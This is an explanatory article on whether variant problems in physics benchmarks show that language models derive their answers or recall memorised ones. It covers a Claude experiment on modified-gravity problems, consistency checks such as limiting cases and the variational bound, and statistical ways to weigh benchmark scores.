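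Both kinds of test leave out part of research. CritPt's questions specify the symbols, conventions and units so that a program can grade the answers. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, told The News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He thinks the interesting physics starts earlier, when someone encounters a confusing phenomenon and builds a model to explain it.

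### Nine problems with one method

Hell and Thiele wrote a family of problems that fall between new problems and variants. The same general procedure solves all of them, but their details differ too much for anyone to solve them by substituting into one formula.

The problems concern modified theories of gravity, which add terms to Einstein's equations. A physicist who proposes such a theory needs to know its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its fields can change. An ordinary particle on a line has one degree of freedom, which is half the number of values (position and velocity) needed to determine its future motion. Einstein's theory describes space-time with ten quantities at each point, but its equations leave only two degrees of freedom.

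To find the degrees of freedom, the solver chooses a background, such as an expanding universe, and solves the equations for it. The solver then adds small ripples and expands the action, the expression from which the equations of motion follow, to second order in those ripples. Eliminating every ripple that the others determine leaves the degrees of freedom.

Hell and Thiele gave Claude Opus 4.6 access to Maple, a symbolic algebra program, and up to 100 rounds of calculation per problem. One of the nine problems was a famous model of the early universe, and the other eight used a recently proposed type of theory so that the literature would contain no solution. They ran each problem once with each of four kinds of help. The table separates the three problems set in flat, unchanging space-time from the six in an expanding universe.

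| Help in the prompt | Flat space-time solved | Expanding universe solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten worked examples | 2/3 | 3/6 | 5/9 |
| Three general examples | 0/3 | 5/6 | 5/9 |
| Three examples tailored to earlier mistakes | 3/3 | 4/6 | 7/9 |
| Written instructions, no examples | 2/3 | 1/6 | 3/9 |

Worked examples seem to help, but nine problems with one run each are too few to measure how much. With only the written instructions, Claude did little of the calculation in Maple and restarted the program an average of nine times per problem, compared with about twice when it had examples.

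The score of 7 out of 9 may not carry over to new problems, because Hell and Thiele designed the tailored examples after seeing which of these nine Claude had failed. They also added a sentence explaining that "flat background" meant space-time without expansion. With the three general examples, Claude had failed all three flat problems because it took the phrase to mean an expanding universe. Cosmologists do call an expanding universe flat if its space is uncurved, so these failures were partly due to ambiguous wording. The marking was also inconsistent, because two flat problems passed in the run with written instructions even though Claude had misread them the same way.

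Claude also tended to omit steps that the examples didn't show. The tailored set no longer included an example with ripples in an additional field, and Claude left those ripples out of two problems that needed them. It had solved both problems when given the three general examples. This looks more like following a pattern than deriving each step from the theory.

On the famous problem, by contrast, Claude used a technique that came from its training and not from the examples. It replaced a complicated function f(R) of the space-time curvature R with

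f(χ) + f′(χ)(R − χ),

where χ is a new field. The equation for χ is then f″(χ)(R − χ) = 0, which makes χ equal to R as long as f″(χ) isn't zero. With the three general examples, Claude also applied this technique to one of the new theories and got the right result, but it didn't account for the condition on f″. Hell and Thiele passed the solution because their rules allowed a missed subtlety if the final result was correct. The technique was remembered, and it worked on a problem that Claude could not have seen.

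In the strangest failure, which came with the ten examples, Claude solved one of the flat problems correctly, decided the result was too trivial, and switched to curved space-time, which led to a wrong final answer. It did not make this mistake on another problem that described the flat background in the same way. Hell and Thiele compare this to how students behave in an examination. A grader that saw only the final answer would have wrongly recorded a failure to do the physics, because Claude had solved the original problem before switching to a different one.

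In two pairs of problems in the set, both problems use the same theory and the same type of ripple and differ only in the background, so each pair amounts to an original and a changed-condition variant. Hell and Thiele don't analyse them this way, but in their results Claude never solved both problems of a pair with the same kind of help. The reasons varied from misreading the question to a faulty calculation, so this isn't evidence that Claude reused one solution for the other. But in these pairs, success on one problem was a poor predictor of success on the other.

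Hell and Thiele also repeated four of the failed runs with Claude's thinking mode on, and all four failed again. The limit was only 1,024 thinking tokens (word fragments), but they report that Claude made little use of them.

### Checking answers against each other

Researchers can sometimes find mistakes without knowing the right answer by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Even if a tester doesn't know the correct output for one input, they may know how the output should change when the input changes.

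A particle between two hard walls (a hard-walled quantum well) is a simple case. Its lowest energy is inversely proportional to the square of the well's width, so doubling the width must divide the energy by four. For an electron, the energy is 0.376 electronvolts (eV) in a well 1 nanometre wide and 0.094 eV in one twice as wide. If a model gives 0.376 and 0.188 eV, or 0.376 eV for both widths, a grader can tell without an answer key that at least one answer is wrong.

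However, a formula that is wrong by a constant factor passes the doubling test, because the factor cancels when one energy is divided by the other. Checking the units doesn't catch the error either. The only quantities in the problem are ħ, m and L, and the only way to combine them into an energy is a constant times ħ²/(mL²), so any formula with the right units also passes the doubling test.

Checking the constant takes more physics. By the variational principle, any trial wavefunction that is zero at both walls has an average energy at least as high as the true lowest energy. Choosing ψ = x(L − x) gives 5ħ²/(mL²), so any answer above that must be wrong. The correct value is about 4.93ħ²/(mL²). The table applies all three checks to four possible answers.

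| Answer for width L | Mistake | Right units? | Divided by four when L doubles? | No higher than 5ħ²/(mL²)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π²ħ²/(2mL²) | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| π²ħ²/(2mL) | Left out a square | No | No | Can't compare |
| 2π²ħ²/(mL²) | Gave the second-lowest energy | Yes | Yes | No |
| π²ħ²/(8mL²) | Used zero slope at one wall | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last answer passes every check, although it is for a problem with a different boundary condition. These checks would miss the kind of mistake that a changed-condition variant is designed to reveal. Asking for the wavefunction as well would expose the mistake, because sin(πx/(2L)) isn't zero at the right-hand wall.

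Symmetry provides another check. Lu and colleagues give the example of a particle in a potential that is the same on both sides of the origin. In a state of definite energy, the particle's average position must be zero, whatever the potential's exact shape. The check would catch a mistake that made the wavefunction lopsided, but not one that gave the wrong energy.

### Limiting cases in a research problem

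Limiting cases can test much more complicated answers. In the first question about CritPt's circuit, an error follows each two-qubit gate with probability p. There are 15 equally likely errors, and 12 of them spoil the pair of qubits. The circuit has one gate for each of its two pairs, so the match with the intended state, known as the fidelity, is

F = (1 − 12p/15)².

With no errors (p = 0), F must be 1, and the formula gives 1. At p = 15/16, each of the 15 errors is as likely as no error, so both pairs are completely random. Each pair then matches its intended state with probability 1/4, so F must be 1/16, which the formula also gives.

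The answer to the full challenge is a ratio of two long polynomials in p. It also equals 1 at p = 0, and at p = 15/16 it equals 1/4, as it should for two encoded qubits in a random state. Anyone can check both values with a calculator, even without knowing how to derive the polynomials.

But a formula that passes at both limits can still be wrong in between. For the first question, the much simpler formula F = 1 − p also gives 1 at p = 0 and 1/16 at p = 15/16. At an error probability of 1%, it gives 0.990 instead of 0.984. It underestimates the loss of fidelity by more than a third in the range where a real quantum computer would operate.

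The same method can find faulty answer keys. If the block on the slope is released from rest, increasing the friction should never make it accelerate uphill. A program that tried a few larger friction coefficients would have exposed the fault without needing a physicist to solve each variant.

The tester still has to choose the right relation. Doubling the length of an ordinary string with fixed ends halves its lowest frequency. But in a problem where the wave speed is instead 200 per second times the wavelength, the frequency is 200 Hz at any length. A test based on the usual relation would then reject a correct answer and accept one based on the real-world law.

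### How many errors the checks find

Suppose a model answers many pairs of related questions, and in 20% of the pairs its answers break a relation that correct answers must satisfy. Each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 10% of all the answers are wrong. The true figure could be far higher, because two wrong answers can still satisfy the relation. The two questions in each pair should go to the model in separate sessions, or it could get the second answer by applying the relation to the first.

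Models can run such checks on their own work, but they may not do so unless prompted. Lu and colleagues write that language models can often examine a special case when told to, but are still not very good at choosing a useful one themselves. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) build the checks into PhysKit, a system of instructions for AI agents to check units, trivial cases and how results scale. Separate agents then verify the work without seeing the first agent's reasoning, which should make them less likely to accept its mistakes.

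A check's usefulness depends on its detection rate, the share of wrong answers it flags. Reed and colleagues report that, in their experience, PhysKit reduces the effort of correcting agents' work, but they leave a precise assessment to future work. PHYBench's planted errors are only a rough guide to how well checking units catches mistakes, because DeepSeek-R1 may have corrected some of the errors in other ways.

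Properly measuring how often a check catches wrong answers requires problems with a trusted answer key, even though the check itself doesn't use one. Researchers could collect a model's right and wrong answers to such problems, apply each check, and count how many of each it flags. They should also report the results by type of error, because a check that catches nearly every dropped exponent may miss every misapplied boundary condition.

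## What the results say about trust in a score

People use a benchmark score to judge how a model reaches its answers and to predict how often it will be right on their own problems. Variants can help with both, but a result on a variant is evidence about the model's method only if that result is more likely under some methods than under others.

### Weighing a success and a failure

Suppose one model derives its answers, while another recalls formulas without checking that they apply. Both solve 95% of variants that change only the numbers (percentages in this example are illustrative, not measured), because a remembered formula handles new numbers as well as a derivation does. Both kinds of model are equally likely to solve such a variant (95/95 = 1), so even a thousand successes would not help show which kind an unknown model is.

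On changed-condition variants, the deriving model solves 90% and the recalling model 20%, perhaps because a few of the changed problems need formulas the recalling model has memorized. The deriving model is therefore 90/20 = 4.5 times as likely to solve a given variant. For an observer who starts with even odds, three independent successes make the odds 4.5³, or about 91 to 1, in favour of derivation. The recalling model fails 80% of the time and the deriving model 10%, so each failure favours recall by 8 to 1.

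If a model that derives its answers solves 90% of such variants and one that recalls them solves 20%, seven successes and three failures favour derivation by about 73 to 1 (4.5⁷/8³). Five of each favour recall by about 18 to 1. Six successes and four failures favour derivation by only 2 to 1, and should make the observer doubt both descriptions, because the first model would get exactly six out of ten right about 1.1% of the time and the second about 0.6% of the time. A model that derives some answers and recalls others, and so solves 60%, would get exactly six right 25% of the time.

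Failing a problem after its numbers are changed can be evidence that a model memorised the original answer. Suppose a model that has memorised answers but no formulas fails 95% of these variants, while a model that derives its answers fails 5%. The memorising model is then 19 times as likely to fail. But the model that derives its answers will fail more often if the new numbers make the arithmetic harder or the answer key is wrong. If it fails 40%, the memorising model is only 2.4 times as likely to fail, so a failure is much weaker evidence of memorisation. Researchers can't know how strong the evidence is unless they measure these other causes of failure.

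Changed-condition variants are likewise weaker evidence if they are simply harder than the originals. If a model that derives its answers solves only 50% of them, a success favours derivation over recall by 2.5 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1, and a failure favours recall by only 1.6 to 1.

### Whether a drop shows pattern matching

ABench-Physics and SciDA both treat their score drops as evidence of how models reach their answers, but they make different claims. ABench-Physics blames superficial pattern matching. But a model that puts new numbers into a remembered formula should still do well when only the numbers change, so a drop on those problems is not evidence of that kind of pattern matching. It suggests that something about the original numbers helped the model.

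*SciDA* attributes the drop in scores on changed problems to contamination. It argues that mathematics and physics problems draw on a fairly uniform set of classic numerical patterns, which models can memorise. But outside biology, most of the errors it found when inspecting wrong answers were in calculation. The paper takes this as a sign that the models generalise well in those subjects and are limited mainly by their ability to calculate. If that is right, weak arithmetic caused part of the drop.

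The most detailed published criticism of this type of conclusion concerns school mathematics. *GSM-Symbolic* took lower scores on variants as a sign of limits in the models' reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* retested 20 of the 25 models from *GSM-Symbolic*, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty among the 100 original questions. With the original prompt, the difference between originals and variants was statistically significant for only eight models. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so some of the eight differences are probably real. But the variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight differences were no longer significant.

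The critics then changed the worked examples in the prompt to see what would remove the drop. They tried rewording the examples, listing the known quantities under a heading, and having the model write a Python function to do the calculation. The table gives their explanations for five models.

| Model | When the drop appeared | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | With reworded examples, but not when the examples listed the quantities | Losing track of which value belongs to which object |
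| Phi-2 | With both text formats, but not when the model wrote code | Weak arithmetic with larger numbers |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B | Only with the original prompt, and with little or no sensitivity to large numbers | Patterns learned in training |
| Llama 3 8B | Only with the original prompt, but the new text formats greatly lowered accuracy and produced many empty answers | Trouble following an unfamiliar format while solving a problem |

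The critics therefore attribute the drop mainly to learned patterns in only two models, where they found no other explanation. They acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to the prompt's format could produce similar results. A drop that is no longer statistically significant may also still exist. Their work shows that a drop can have several causes, but it doesn't rule out memorisation in any of the models.

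*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a newer test on the same 100 questions, also found large differences between models. It covers several kinds of perturbation, each at more than one strength. Added distractions had some effect, as in earlier studies, but only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed. A drop in one model's score is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

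Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular way of shifting those numbers together. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) describes a direction associated with reasoning rather than recall, and tests the effect of shifting four models' numbers along or against it while they answered. Shifting against it lowered scores on the GSM-Symbolic variants more than on GSM8K, the original benchmark. A small shift against it slightly raised GSM8K scores.

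This result fits the researchers' suspicion that the models solved some GSM8K questions from memory. But the GSM-Symbolic variants also have larger numbers, so the push may have hurt the models' arithmetic. Researchers need to control for such differences when they look inside a model, just as they do when they test its answers.

### Derivation and recall in the same model

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an early study, supports the idea that a model can mix derivation and recall. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks, each with its usual rules and with altered ones. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 28 is 30. In base 9, 27 + 35 = 63, but a model that follows ordinary arithmetic will answer 62.

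The researchers also asked much simpler questions, such as which number comes next, to check that the models understood the altered rules. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the altered tasks than on the familiar ones. But most results on the altered tasks were better than guessing, so some of the models' ability carried over.

Two details suggest that memory helped with the familiar versions. GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases as the numbers got longer. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. The models are too old for their scores to provide much evidence about current ones, but the conclusion is a good reason not to sort models into those that derive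 answers and those that recall them.

Zhang tested models on two invented sets of physical laws and on Aristotle's mechanics. Zhang argues that accuracy cannot in principle distinguish understanding physics from having seen similar problems before, even on benchmarks with variants, such as ABench-Physics. On this view, if one model scores 90% and another 91%, the scores don't show what kind of thinking the second can do that the first can't.

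This is a good argument about numerical variants, where a model that remembers a formula should score the same as one that derives it, but it is too strong for changed-condition variants, where the two should score differently. Zhang also cites the lower accuracy on GSM-Symbolic as a sign that models rely much more on matching surface symbols than on derivation, which would be impossible to infer if accuracy contained no information about a model's method.

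A user may not care how a model reaches its answers, provided it gets the intended problems right. Wu and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a model that could do only the familiar version of a task would still be useful. How much the method matters depends on how often the conditions change. The two illustrative models from earlier both solve 95% of standard problems, but when the conditions change, the deriving model solves 90% and the recalling model 20%. If 5% of a user's problems have changed conditions, the deriving model will be right 94.8% of the time and the recalling model 91.3%. If half of them do, the figures are 92.5% and 57.5%.

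Only the first user could reasonably ignore how the models work. Many users won't know which group they are in, because a single word can change a problem's conditions.

### Comparisons with people

People also rely on surface resemblance. For *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked beginners and advanced physics students to sort textbook problems into groups. The beginners tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes, while the advanced students tended to group them by the principle needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy. A beginner who treats all inclined planes alike may well apply the formula for a sliding block to one that friction holds in place. But the study didn't measure how much people's scores fall when a problem changes.

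*Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues, 2025) summarises research that divides problem solving into four phases: representing the situation in physical terms, choosing a strategy, carrying it out and evaluating the result. Researchers generally consider the first two the most important. Choosing a strategy includes asking under which conditions a concept applies, and the mathematics that follows is usually more routine.

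Numerical variants mostly retest this routine mathematics, because the situation and the strategy stay the same. Changed-condition variants retest the choice of strategy, which is closer to what separated the advanced students from the beginners in 1981.

Tschisgale and colleagues found that, on average, GPT-4o and o1-preview both outperformed participants in the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. Many of the competition's problems are not public, so memorised answers are less likely to explain the models' scores than they would be on a well-known benchmark. But the comparison used the original problems, so it doesn't show how well the models or the students would cope with changed ones.

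Other human scores have the same limitation. Zhang cites 61.9% for human experts on the original PHYBench problems, compared with 36.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 65% for experts answering GPQA Diamond questions in their own field. Neither ABench-Physics nor SciDA reports human scores on both originals and variants, so it's impossible to say whether the average drop of 22.5 points on ABench-Physics is large by human standards. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules when time is short but could adapt if they had enough of it, though they didn't test this.

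A matched test would give people the original problems and the variants under the same time limit and scoring rule. Different people would attempt each version, so nobody could reuse a method from one on the other. If their scores also fell by about 20 points, the drop would not reveal a weakness specific to language models. It also would not show that the models derive their answers, since the people might be matching patterns too.

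The comparison with people may also depend on how the problems are changed. In their survey, Song and colleagues distinguish failures that people typically avoid from those that resemble human biases, such as distraction by irrelevant information and sensitivity to wording. But earlier information interferes with the recall of newer information much more in language models than in people. A human baseline for problems with irrelevant details therefore couldn't replace one for problems with changed conditions.

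### Reading a score for a new problem

Users who want to know how a model will do on a new problem should look for a test that changes problems in the same ways that their own differ from textbook ones.

| Intended use | Closest test | Most useful figure |
|---|---|---|
| One standard calculation with many sets of inputs | Numerical variants | All-variants accuracy |
| Questions in people's own words, with unnecessary information | Reworded questions and irrelevant details | Average accuracy on these variants |
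| Familiar systems with unusual boundaries or approximations | Changed-condition variants | Average accuracy, and the share of errors that match the old solution |
| The consequences of a hypothetical law | Counterfactual laws stated in the question | Average accuracy on the altered versions |
| A calculation nobody has published | New, unpublished problems | Accuracy on a single attempt |

Average accuracy estimates how likely a model is to answer one question correctly. All-variants accuracy is more useful to someone who needs a whole series of answers to be right, but it depends on the length of the series. A model that gets all three variants of a problem right may still fail somewhere in a series of fifty. The share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts is also relevant to someone who can reliably recognise a correct answer, but it is misleading for anyone who can't.

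The drop in a model's score when problems are changed helps to diagnose the model, but it is a poor way to choose between models. On ABench-Physics, o3 had a larger drop than GPT-4o but still solved more of the variant sets (51% against 39%), so it was the better choice for those problems.

Scores on the original problems also have some value. Wu and colleagues found that models with better scores under familiar rules usually did better under altered ones too. The same is true of ABench-Physics, where the correlation between original and variant scores is 0.95 across the 15 models in Zhang and colleagues' table (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Among the 12 models that solved at least 67% of the originals, it is only 0.63. An original score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it is less useful for choosing between strong models, and it isn't enough by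 itself to predict how far a model's score will fall when the problems are changed.

A user can estimate accuracy on a mixture of problems by weighting the score for each type by its expected share. Suppose a model solves 95% of numerical variants and 70% of changed-condition variants in the relevant field, and the user expects a fifth of the new problems to have changed conditions. The expected accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. In 100 problems, the model would make about six errors on the 20 with changed conditions and four on the other 80. If the user can recognise those 20, checking them by hand would catch about six of the ten errors.

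This estimate applies only to the model and settings the researchers tested, because turning on a reasoning mode or adding a code interpreter can change the scores considerably.

The choice of numbers in the problems also affects a score. Across the 50 sets of variants in *GSM-Symbolic*, Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. That gap is larger than the usual variation because it compares the extremes of 50 results, and a standard deviation of about 2.7 points would be enough to produce it. Even so, a lead of one or two points on a single set is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

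Adding more variants of the same problems makes a score more precise, but only up to a point. Results on variants of one problem tend to go together, because a model that understands winches will probably solve most of the winch variants. The critics of GSM-Symbolic allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related questions instead of individual ones when they estimated the uncertainty. A standard formula gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative:

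effective number = Nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here N is the number of problems, m is the number of variants of each, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same problem. Every variant counts as a separate question if ρ is 0, while all the variants of a problem count as one question if ρ is 1.

The beta distribution fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ABench-Physics implies a ρ of 0.29. With that value, three variants of each of 100 problems count as about 190 separate questions, and even an unlimited number of variants would count as only about 350.

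The same problem affects the odds in favour of derivation. Three successes on changed-condition variants gave odds of 91 to 1 because they were independent. If all three concerned a particle in a box, and solving one guaranteed solving the others, they would count as one success and the odds would be 4.5 to 1.

SymPyBench shows how large the difference can be. Its 15,045 instances appear to come from about 71 problems, or roughly 212 instances each. If ρ is again 0.29, they measure a model's accuracy only as precisely as about 246 unrelated questions would. For a model that scores 65%, treating every instance as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points, but 3 points is more realistic.
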